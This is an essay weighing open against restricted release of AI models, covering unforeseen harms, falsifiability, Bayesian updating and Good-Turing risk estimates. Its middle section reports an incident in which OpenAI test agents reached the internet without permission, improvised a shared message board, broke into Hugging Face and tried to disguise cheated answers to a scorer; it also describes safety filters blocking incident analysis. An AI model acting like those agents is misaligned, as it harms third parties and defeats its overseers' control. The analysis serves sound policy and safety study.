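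Lambert points out that the public record ties most existing AI attacks to closed models. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, notes that attackers who use a hosted model risk exposing their methods and targets to the provider. Providers will therefore report misuse of closed models, while misuse of open ones may never be linked to a particular model, so the public record may understate it. We know that some misuse of open models occurs. Axios mentions researchers who found that open-source AI agents had taken part in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. They reported this in the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before its weights were public.

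So a quiet month is good evidence that publishing such a model doesn't lead to immediate disaster, but weak evidence about slower harms, because intruders can stay hidden for longer than that. There were also benefits over the same period. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Defenders can also run GLM-5.3 as easily as attackers can.

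The debate has since extended well beyond the measurements. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes a public dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Both companies have a lot of money at stake.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious recorded damage came from models that the public could not download, including one that the public could not use at all. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in.

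OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks. It had reduced their refusals for the test and meant to keep them off the internet, but they got online, broke into Hugging Face and took material related to the test. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but the attack was mainly the work of a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

At first this looked like an attempt to steal the answers. OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that the agents (copies of the models, each working on a task) could already produce answers by cheating, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make those answers look legitimate (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 agents joined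 in. OpenAI had set them up to work separately, but they improvised a shared message board. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the effort gained them nothing, because the scorer didn't check for what they were trying to hide.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. It also reports that they read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that users download. The intrusion did real damage, but it fell far short of what Shevlane and colleagues call an extreme risk.

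People had foreseen this kind of incident. Hugging Face wrote that it matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting, Fortune (2026) noted that researchers had warned of such incidents for years, and ChinaTalk discussed why people who work in AI safety weren't surprised. This is consistent with OpenAI calling the incident "unprecedented" and with Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which describes it as the first publicly known case of an AI system designing and carrying out such an attack by itself. In Carpenter and colleagues' terms, the event moved from the catastrophes that somebody has imagined to those that have occurred, though on a small scale.

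The surprising part was how the harm happened. A company caused it by testing for a known danger, and no human directed the attack. OpenAI's strongest safeguards were those on the products it sold to customers, and it had switched them off for the test. Its remaining precautions were based on the assumption that each agent was working alone. Hugging Face faced a familiar kind of harm, although the attacker was unfamiliar. Its detection system picked up the intrusion, and the company closed the holes and replaced the stolen credentials much as it would have after a human attack.

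Only some people at OpenAI were unaware of the danger. One internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May, and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what it meant. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, it traced the attack to its own agents. Much of this was a failure to pass on and act on what colleagues had already seen, which better internal reporting would have helped with but restricting outsiders' access would not.

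Still, OpenAI had not anticipated that its agents could communicate without authorisation. The company believes this behaviour came from training agents to work in teams, and that they carried the habit over to tasks where it had given them no means of communicating. Looking back, OpenAI found that the behaviour had become more common during one training run. This is fairly good evidence that new models have abilities their developers haven't found.

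The incident is much weaker evidence for restricting public access. OpenAI had not published the weights of either model, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. The prototype that drove most of the attack was already limited to internal use, the tightest form of restriction. Supporters of restriction can answer that a developer with full control of its servers still failed to notice the attack for a week, and that someone running a private copy might not be looking at all. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon. It was also able to deactivate and encrypt the prototype after the incident, which would have been useless if the weights had been public. Those are good points, but they concern a danger that is now known and that a developer can test for.

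Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, draws the broader conclusion in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that "nobody really knows what havoc these systems are going to cause". He also predicts more incidents "of this type", but that is a known harm, and the prediction had come true by August. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

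Hugging Face ran into an unexpected problem when it first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack material. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own servers. It then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials had to leave its systems. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, remarks on how odd it was that a Chinese open model helped an American company that an American model had attacked.

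Hugging Face, a company full of AI specialists, wrote that it "did not anticipate" this obstacle. Restrictions meant to prevent harm had also hindered the response to it. Anyone who counts the unforeseen harms of access therefore has to count those of restriction too. Hugging Face has a reason to stress this because its business depends on open models, but it added that the episode was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised having a capable model ready on one's own machines before an incident. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access through a programme for trusted defenders, which would also have solved the problem if it had come earlier.

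### Weaknesses in cryptography

In November and December 2026, AI found two weaknesses in an old, short-key version of RSA, a long-established method for encrypting and signing data that is used to protect private messages and payments. *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had found both within weeks, with guidance from human experts.

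Anthropic then published four papers on lattice cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model had produced the results. One paper describes a new attack, while the other three support the security of some lattice systems, according to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). A panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack, which needs a quantum computer, does not break the current US standards, but the panel expects the attack to improve.

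It is hard to call this a new kind of harm. Cryptographers have always worried that somebody will find a way to break a system, which is why they publish their designs for others to attack. The surprise was that an AI did it, and the timing. The model that made the lattice discoveries was internal, like the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so limits on public access would not have prevented those discoveries. Such limits could affect who makes the next discovery and whether that person discloses it.

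Other findings are harder to judge because they are secret. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reported unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. These led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop such research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, announced no pause. It said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models helping people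 develop new attacks.

These findings are an undisclosed risk, known to the companies and the officials but not to the public. Outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses are or whether anyone should have expected them, so they can't cite the findings as proof that AI creates dangers nobody could have imagined. The reported request also differs from restricting access to a model, because it would stop some of the people most likely to find the next weakness from looking for it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to this in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

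### Was any of it a new kind of harm?

AI models probably haven't caused security harms that nobody foresaw. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues gave both cyberattacks and models that evade human control as examples, and together these describe the Hugging Face attack quite well.

But a vague enough warning will eventually match some event, so it deserves little credit when it does. ChinaTalk notes that people have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s, and it never arrived. We can instead ask how well the warnings had prepared the people concerned. They had prepared OpenAI least. It knew that its models could hack and that models cheat on tests, but it had not prepared for hundreds of supposedly separate agents working together to do both. At that level of detail, the event was close to an unknown unknown, at least for the managers responsible.

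The record is also skewed towards harms that people already know how to recognise. Break-ins leave logs, and security researchers have benchmarks for hacking and often publish what they find. A new kind of harm might not look like a security incident, and people might not connect it with an AI model. The absence of such harms from the record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that none have occurred. It is still some evidence against the gravest cases, because a catastrophe that killed tens of thousands of people would be hard to miss even if its cause were unclear.

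The cases give less support to the claim that users will discover what testers missed. Each time, the developer discovered the capability or its models displayed it before users found it. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do before announcing it, Z.ai measured GLM-5.3's skills before publishing the weights, and OpenAI's agents broke out of a test that no customer had access to. Companies may just be better placed than users to notice and announce these surprises. But if most dangerous surprises happen before release, a policy that restricts only public use will come too late to prevent them.

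## Is the argument unfalsifiable?

When critics point out that AI models probably haven't caused a harm that nobody foresaw, supporters of restriction can reply that it hasn't happened yet. Supporters could give the same reply in ten years or a hundred, so critics call the claim unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would contradict it.

The charge of unfalsifiability applies to the claim that users will find gravely harmful uses that nobody foresaw, but not to the whole argument. The premise that nobody can undo a release, for instance, would be false if somebody invented a way to recall released weights.

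### A claim with no end date

The disputed claim is that the release of some model will at some time cause a severe harm that nobody foresaw. This is a bare existence claim, with no limit on which model or when. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability his test of whether a theory is scientific, held that observation can confirm such a claim but can never refute it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns. Seeing one would prove that unicorns exist, but failing to see one in one place doesn't prove that there are none elsewhere.

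Scientific laws have the opposite form. The conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines, so one working machine would refute it, but no number of failed machines could prove it. "No release will ever cause a severe unforeseen harm" has the same form. One such harm would refute critics who believe it. Their opponents can't be refuted in the same way, but that doesn't make the critics more likely to be right.

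Popper allowed that an existence claim can become testable when it comes with a theory that gives more detail about the thing. For example, chemists looked in vain for element 72, hafnium, until the physicist Niels Bohr predicted several of its properties. Supporters of restriction can't describe an unforeseen harm this way, because then it would be foreseen. But they can still make their claim testable by predicting how often such harms will happen and how bad they will be.

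Computer security has long had this problem. Herley (2016) shows in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that nobody can falsify a prediction that an event will occur unless the prediction gives a time limit. Herley had used a six-letter password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the warning that somebody will guess it, because somebody still could.

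Such warnings cause a practical problem when people use them to justify precautions. A newly discovered attack can show that a precaution is needed, but no observation can show that it isn't, so the list of precautions can only "ratchet upward". For example, someone with a hundred accounts who followed the standard advice to use a strong, different password for each would have to memorise the equivalent of 1,362 digits of pi.

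If a government restricts a model because of dangers nobody can name, no period without incidents can prove the restriction unnecessary. That is the best reason to take the charge of unfalsifiability seriously. Herley thinks an unnecessary precaution is more tolerable if it burdens people once than if the burden continues. Restricting access mostly imposes a continuing burden, since researchers and customers go without the model for as long as the restriction lasts.

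Changing "will" to "may" doesn't help. As Herley observes, a warning that something bad can happen if you skip a precaution only means that nothing has made it impossible.

### Andreessen and Thorstad

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) called the position of people who fear that AI will kill everyone "non-scientific" and asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He complained that they mostly answer "You can't prove it won't happen!" and use this to justify extreme measures, including air strikes on data centres.

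Andreessen's target is much wider than the argument about access to models, and he treats people doing bad things with AI as a separate risk, under its own heading. His questions still apply to the access argument, though. The hardest one for supporters of restriction is how anybody would know that a "danger zone" was getting close without knowing which test scores to look at.

Andreessen's position isn't easy to test either. He says it is a category error to think AI could decide to kill people, because AI is not alive. It's hard to imagine what evidence, short of the catastrophe itself, would count against this.

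David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has a better objection, about evidence more than testability. He writes about how effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, estimate the risk that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential. He thinks they suffer from "regression to the inscrutable". When they study asteroids or supervolcanoes closely, they conclude that these probably won't cause either outcome, and they are left most worried about the threats that are hardest to study, such as future AI.

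In *David Thorstad*, an episode of their bioethics podcast, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad whether it might be reasonable to think that if there is a large danger, and it isn't in the places people have searched, it must be somewhere else. He agreed that this follows if you already know the total danger is large. If you don't, every threat that turns out to be small is a reason to lower your estimate of the rest.

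Gibert illustrates this with a book. If you know that one of fifty sentences is false, and the forty-nine you have checked are true, the last one must be false. But if you had no particular reason to expect a mistake, forty-nine true sentences should make you trust the fiftieth more.

Some people who worry about AI accept that they fear most what they understand least, and think this is rational. They expect that proper study would probably show the risk to be small, but they can't yet rule out that it is large, as they more or less can with asteroids. That is a coherent reason to keep some probability on the risk and to fund research into it, but not to raise the probability each time another danger turns out to be small.

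Thorstad's point may apply better to the release of models than to the risks he was discussing. Asteroids have nothing to do with AI, so learning that one is less dangerous is hardly evidence about the other. The abilities of a single model are more closely related. If a model is poor at chemistry, hacking and persuasion, it probably isn't very capable in general, and so is less likely to have a dangerous skill that nobody tested for. By the same reasoning, when tests in 2026 showed that models had become very good at hacking, that was some reason to raise one's estimate of what else they could do.

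Thorstad also says that when he pressed effective altruists for a detailed account of how a pandemic could end humanity, they told him it was too dangerous to share. He asked a senior figure why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. If they do have such an account, the risk it describes is undisclosed rather than an unknown unknown.

### Acting on a claim that nobody can refute

Supporters can reply that they aren't proposing a scientific theory. Popper used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that he accepted that unscientific theories could be enlightening. "This house will burn down one day" is also an existence claim with no end date, and people buy insurance because of it. To decide whether to buy, they need a rough idea of the probability and cost of a fire.

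This is a good answer to Andreessen, at least logically. It's a weaker answer to Thorstad, because a decision-maker still needs a probability, and there is no count of unknown unknowns to base it on, as there is for the fires that insurers cover.

The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that the probability doesn't have to be high. If one credible account of the future involves enormous stakes, even a 1 percent chance that it is right makes the stakes high on average, whatever the other 99 percent looks like. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people assign the 1 percent without offering new evidence for it.

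Thorstad objects that anyone can invent a scenario and claim it has some chance of happening. Pascal's Wager says people should believe in God because there is some chance of an infinite reward. The usual objection is that there might instead be a god who punishes believers, and people can invent any number of other gods. Thorstad adds the example of a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, to which he would assign a probability below 10<sup>-100</sup>. He thinks a probability of 1 percent has to be argued for, because there are so many incompatible stories about the future that most of them must have tiny probabilities.

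Chappell answered in the comments that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't assume his own starting point is the right one. He also thinks that refusing to give a number is in practice the same as choosing zero.

Chappell and Thorstad were arguing about humanity's long-term future. Chappell's position is easier to defend when applied to the release of models, because it is much less outlandish to suppose that somebody will find a harmful use the developer missed. Supposing that the harm will be severe is a bigger step. Thorstad's worry about inventing gods also still applies, because a release might lead to an unforeseen defence, and a restriction might cause an unforeseen harm, as when safety filters hindered Hugging Face's investigation. Assigning a 1 percent chance to unforeseen harm from a release without considering these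 other possibilities leaves the calculation incomplete.

### Forty harmless releases

The claim becomes testable once somebody gives it a rate, a period and a severity. Suppose one analyst thinks each release of a powerful model has a 5 percent chance of causing, within two years, an unforeseen harm that costs more than $10 billion. Another thinks the chance is 0.1 percent. You have no idea who is right, so you give each estimate a probability of one half. Developers then release forty such models, and two years after the last release, no such harm has occurred.

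If the first analyst is right, the chance of forty harmless releases in a row is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.129. If the second is right, it is 0.999<sup>40</sup>, or about 0.961. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what actually happened, and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. Because the starting probabilities are equal, they cancel out:

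0.129 / (0.129 + 0.961) ≈ 0.12

The probability of the 5 percent hypothesis has fallen from 50 percent to about 12 percent, and your estimate of the danger from the next release has fallen from 2.55 percent to about 0.7 percent.

But if the first analyst had said 1 in 10,000 and the second had said there was no risk, you would learn little from the same record, as the last column of the table shows.

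| Harmless releases in a row | Probability of the 5 percent hypothesis, against 0.1 percent | Probability of the 1 in 10,000 hypothesis, against zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 38% | 49.98% |
| 20 | 27% | 49.95% |
| 40 | 12% | 49.9% |
| 80 | 2% | 49.8% |

It would take about 20,000 harmless releases to lower the probability of the 1 in 10,000 hypothesis to 12 percent. So the argument is falsifiable for high rates of harm, but for practical purposes it isn't for very low ones. Low rates can still matter. If the harm would cost $500 billion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it is an expected loss of $50 million per release, which may be more than many restrictions cost. A record of harmless releases can't settle that dispute, so the two analysts would need another kind of evidence.

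The conclusion also depends on how likely someone thought the hypothesis was at the start. Someone who began 90 percent sure of the 5 percent hypothesis would still give it a 55 percent probability after forty harmless releases, while someone who began at 10 percent would have dropped to 1.5 percent. Both would have lowered their estimates substantially, but they would still disagree.

In Popper's strict sense, even the 5 percent claim is unfalsifiable, because forty harmless releases, or four hundred, could be luck. The same is true of a claim that a coin is fair. Popper's view was that physicists deal with this by deciding to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. This works as long as people make that decision before they see the results.

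### Past releases and the next one

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that every release carries the same risk, since developers keep making models more capable. Forty harmless releases of models that could barely write a working program are very little evidence about the risk of releasing a model that can break into companies' networks.

Suppose the 5 percent risk applies only to models above some level of ability, weaker models carry a 0.1 percent risk, and only five of the forty were above that level. Then the probability of the 5 percent hypothesis falls from 50 percent to 44 percent, instead of to 12 percent. If none of the forty were above it, the probability stays at 50 percent.

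A gradual rise has much the same effect. If the risk grows by a fifth with each release and reaches 5 percent at the forty-first, most of the early releases would have been almost harmless, so you would expect a clean record. If this hypothesis starts at even odds against a constant risk of 0.1 percent, forty releases without incident lower its probability only to about 45 percent, even though it implies that the next release is as dangerous as the first analyst feared.

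This point is sound, but it is also convenient, because someone can make it after every harmless release. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought Marxism had begun as a genuine science that made predictions, but that its followers added assumptions to rescue it when those predictions failed. Saying "The danger was never in this model, it's in the next one" could be a similar rescue. Thorstad accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute that became MIRI, of something similar. He says Yudkowsky first claimed that only a superhuman AI could save humanity from self-replicating nanomachines, and later that superhuman AI would itself kill everyone unless somebody stopped it.

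It matters whether people committed beforehand to a claim that events could count against. Anderljung and colleagues did so by proposing a threshold of computing power, and MIRI did so by judging that the systems of early 2024 probably would not cause a catastrophe. If models well above a proposed threshold have been public for years without a severe surprise, the people who proposed it should lower their estimate of the risk from models of that size, and they should say so if they move the threshold.

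The releases are hard to count. The four sizes of GPT-2 could be one release or four. Counting each of the thousands of altered open-weight models as a separate trial would already rule out the 5 percent hypothesis, but most of them are derived from a few originals and can do roughly the same things. If an original is harmless, harmless variants of it add little further evidence.

### When no news is good news

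If you would probably have seen signs of a thing had it been there, not seeing them is a reason to think it isn't there. The more likely you were to see them, the stronger the reason. So the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false as a general rule.

Before the invasion of Iraq, a lack of reports of weapons stockpiles proved little, because few people were well placed to report them. Afterwards inspectors could go where they liked, so their failure to find stockpiles was strong evidence that there weren't any.

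The strength of the evidence from AI releases depends on how many severe surprises people would notice and trace back to a model. The calculation above assumed that they would notice all of them. If they notice only half, forty apparently harmless releases lower the probability of the 5 percent hypothesis to 27 percent instead of 12. If they notice one in ten, it falls only to 45 percent. Anyone on either side who wants to use the record as evidence therefore has a reason to fund better incident reporting.

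Herley gives further reasons why a record without incidents may prove little about a security measure. Passengers have the same experience with or without lifeboats unless the ship sinks. Some attacks are so rare, perhaps one per million users a year, that researchers would have to watch millions of people for several years to see whether a precaution helped. Attackers also adapt, and may ignore a weakness while there is an easier way in.

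If Anthropic found no misuse of Mythos Preview because attackers still have easier routes, the model adds little risk for now, but the risk could rise when defenders close those routes off.

Access to Mythos Preview was also restricted, so supporters can credit the restriction for the fact that nothing happened, and critics can say there was nothing to prevent. Models that anyone can use provide better evidence. A government that restricted every powerful model would therefore stop collecting the evidence that might show it was being too cautious. Releasing a model in stages avoids some of this problem because each stage is a small test of the claim.

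Restrictions on open weights are hard to test by comparing places that have them with places that don't, though that would be the ideal method. Herley suggests a similar comparison for security advice, between people who follow it and people who ignore it. With open weights, an attacker in a country that bans a model can download it from another country and attack victims in both.

### What each side should say in advance

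Popper wrote that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". An advocate of restriction who wants to be open to correction could publish a prediction such as "At least one of the next forty open-weight models that score above a stated level on a stated set of tests will cause more than $10 billion of damage within two years of its release, in a way that is not on the attached list." If each release carried a 5 percent risk of such damage, the prediction would have an 87 percent chance of coming true.

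Anyone can use the attached list to check whether a harm was unforeseen. It should contain every harm the advocate can think of. Entries should be narrower than "cyberattacks", which would cover nearly anything a hacker could do, but broader than individual bugs, because a list of those would leave out nearly everything. Somebody other than the advocate should decide whether an event was on the list and whether the model caused it.

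The advocate should also say what evidence would change their mind, and by how much. For example, they might agree to give up the 5 percent figure after ninety harmless releases, since a run that long would have less than a 1 percent chance if the figure were right. An advocate who believes the rate is 1 in 10,000 can't make a similar commitment, so they should say that the record of releases will never test their view and explain what else supports it. They could perhaps predict smaller surprises, which should be more common than severe ones if their general view is right.

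Critics of the argument should also say in advance how much damage would count against their view, and what would persuade them that attackers couldn't have caused it without the model. One severe surprise would refute the claim that open release is always safe, but critics could explain it away afterwards. They could say that someone had predicted something vaguely like it, that attackers might have managed it with older tools, or that a careless company was at fault rather than the model. Any of these could be true, but if critics can always choose one after the event, their claim that open release is safe becomes as hard to refute as the claim that it is dangerous.

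If researchers showed in a controlled test that a public model gave ordinary people a dangerous ability that was on nobody's list of risks, that should count heavily in favor of the argument, even though nobody had been hurt. It would be direct evidence that such abilities exist and that the developer's tests had missed one, so critics can't reasonably insist on waiting for a disaster.

Most critics make the more modest claim that severe surprises are very rare. A single severe surprise can't strictly refute that claim, but it should greatly reduce their confidence in it. In the worked example, forty harmless releases had lowered the probability of the 5 percent hypothesis to 12 percent. If the forty-first release caused a severe surprise, that probability would rise to 87 percent, because the surprise is fifty times more likely under that hypothesis than under its rival.

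## Can a risk nobody has identified be bounded?

The calculation about forty harmless releases used invented rates of 5 percent and 0.1 percent. A critic can accept that such rates are testable but object that nobody has a real one, so the risk from unknown unknowns can't be measured. If that is right, a government can't weigh that risk against the downsides of a restriction.

Statisticians can estimate how likely you are to meet something of a kind you have never seen, without knowing what it is, but only under strict conditions. The release of an AI model does not meet most of them.

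### Counting what turned up once

According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed the best-known method while working to break the Enigma code in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all types of event that haven't yet appeared in a sample.

Suppose a developer hires a red team, a group of people who attack a model to find out how it can go wrong. They record n findings and sort them into types, s of which turn up exactly once. If the findings are put in random order, the last one is new only if no other finding is of the same type, so the chance that it is new is s/n. If the team keeps working in the same way, its next finding should be about as likely to be new as its last one was. The probability that the next finding is of a new type, called the missing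 mass, is therefore about s/n. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

Algebra gives the same answer. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the probability that a finding is of type i. For type i to turn up exactly once in n + 1 findings, one of them must be of that type and the other n must not, which has probability (n + 1) p<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. Adding this up over all types gives the expected number of types that turn up once. Dividing by n + 1 leaves:

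Σ p<sub>i</sub> (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>

This is also the expected missing mass after n findings, because type i adds p<sub>i</sub> to the missing mass if none of the n findings is of that type, which has probability (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. *Forking* (2026), a paper about overfitting, uses the same identity. The identity holds whatever the probabilities are, and nobody needs to know how many types exist.

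Applying the identity exactly would take one more finding than the team has. Dividing s by n instead estimates the expected missing mass after n − 1 findings, which is slightly too high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a proof that the average excess is at most 1/n.

If the team has 1,000 findings and 60 types turned up only once, the estimate is that about 6 percent (60/1,000) of its next findings will be of a type it has never seen. If the team needed 100,000 attempts to get those 1,000 findings, the chance that its next attempt reveals a new type is only about 0.06 percent, because only about 1 in 100 attempts produces a finding.

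*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also quotes a guarantee on the error in the 6 percent estimate that holds for any set of probabilities. For 1,000 findings and 95 percent confidence, it allows an error of about 16 percentage points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 22 percent. The usual error is much smaller. In *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, Skorski (2021) showed that the typical (root-mean-square) error for 1,000 findings is at most about 2.5 percentage points. If 20 types had turned up exactly twice, his formula would put the typical error in this example at about one point.

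The 6 percent almost certainly consists of many rare types, since the team would have found any single type that common. But the estimate doesn't show how many types there are or what they do.

The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings. If it files every attack on a computer under "hacking", hardly any types will turn up only once, and the estimate will be close to zero. If it counts every bug as a separate type, all 1,000 findings could be unique, and the estimate would be 100 percent. As with the surprises of 2026, a finding should count as a new type only if it would need a new kind of defence.

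### Software that hasn't crashed yet

Software testers already apply this estimate to security. They often use fuzzing, feeding a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any makes it crash. A week of fuzzing without a crash doesn't prove that a program is safe, and testers have mostly relied on experience to decide when to stop. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a medical device certification scheme that used fuzzing but didn't specify how much was enough.

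Böhme's *STADS* (2018) borrows a method ecologists use to estimate how many of a rainforest's insect species they haven't caught. It treats each input that a fuzzer generates to test a program as an insect, and the path the input takes through the code as its species. Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had turned up exactly once. Dividing the second number by the first gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. Nothing had crashed, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the estimated chance of a crash on the next input was no higher. After another 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had turned up exactly once, so the estimate fell to about 8 in 10 million.

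This seems to me a good reply to the claim that you can't, even in principle, measure what you haven't found. But Böhme notes limits on the estimate. The testing tool has to recognise a flaw when it triggers one, and a tool that detects memory errors may miss an attack that quietly gives somebody extra privileges. The fuzzer also has to be able to produce the right input. If it can't simulate a phone's battery running low, it will never find a bug that appears only then. The estimate also applies only to attackers whose tools and resources are no better than the tester's.

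Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the estimate to human users instead of fuzzers. If volunteers try a program before its release and the developer records every bug they each encounter, s/n estimates the chance that the next user will encounter a bug nobody has reported. This estimate is more useful than a count of the remaining bugs, because ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

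One test of the idea used an imaginary program with 20 equally common bugs, so the estimate could be compared with the true value.

| Encounters with bugs | Average estimate | Average true missing mass | Samples where the estimate was at least as high as the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |
| 200 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

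On average, s/n overstates the danger, but it can understate it in a single sample, even though Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound that errs towards overstating the danger, "never understating it". With 50 encounters, the estimate was too low 43 percent of the time. For example, if two of the 20 bugs never turned up and four turned up exactly once, the missing mass would be 10 percent but the estimate would be 8 percent. A developer tests a program before release only once, so it can't tell whether its estimate is too low. It would need to add a margin for error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest.

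The developer also has to count repeats. Public bug lists are unsuitable because most bugs appear in them once, however many users they affect. Red-team reports may well have the same problem. If testers get no credit for rediscovering a known flaw, they will leave it out. A list of 1,000 different findings will then give a meaningless estimate of 100 percent.

### No events in 300 trials

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. Suppose testers try 300 times to make a model do something seriously harmful and fail every time. If each attempt has probability p of succeeding, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1 percent. At any higher rate, the chance of 300 straight failures would have been less than 5 percent, so statisticians call 1 percent the 95 percent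 upper limit. The rule gets its name because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the limit after n failures about 3/n.

This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 1 percent. To say that, you would need a starting probability, as in the Bayesian calculation about harmless releases.

The rule of three doesn't require anyone to describe the event in advance, as long as they would recognise it afterwards. "Any harm that costs more than $10 billion" is specific enough. But small probabilities take a lot of trials to rule out. Forty harmless releases give an upper limit of about 7 percent on the chance that a release causes such harm, and it would take about 30,000 to bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000. Testers can make 30,000 attempts to misuse a model, but developers won't release that many powerful models soon.

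### From testers to attackers

Both methods assume that future events come from the same source as past ones, with the same probabilities. But when a developer releases a model, the people using it change, and if the weights are open, the model can change too.

Attackers build on whatever partly works and look where they think testers didn't, so their attempts aren't random. Böhme found that the Good-Turing estimate worked fairly well even for a fuzzer that adapted its search based on earlier successes, but one of his forecasts of how much of the program the fuzzer would reach was far too low. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5 percent of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7 percent, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent because the adaptive search had made a sudden breakthrough. A human attacker who finds a productive line of attack could cause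 a similar jump.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a tiny probability per attempt is not very reassuring if they can automate the attempts on a private copy of the model. Böhme calculated that when the fuzzer's chance of finding a new path had fallen to 8 in 10 million per input, it would still find one in about 15 minutes.

Even users with no bad intentions differ from testers. A red team of fifty security specialists finds the kinds of problems that security specialists think of. A type of misuse too rare to appear in their sample may be common among chemists, stock traders or teenagers. Testing for longer with the same fifty people would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to these users.

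An estimate can also fail if somebody changes the model. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare some bugs to closed doors with further bugs behind them. They argue that the hidden bugs can't add to the estimate for the program as it stands, because users can't reach them without getting through a door. But somebody who removes a model's refusals opens many doors at once, and counts from the original model are of very little use for predicting what that person will find. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI reduced this problem by retraining the model as an attacker might, but only for dangers it had already identified.

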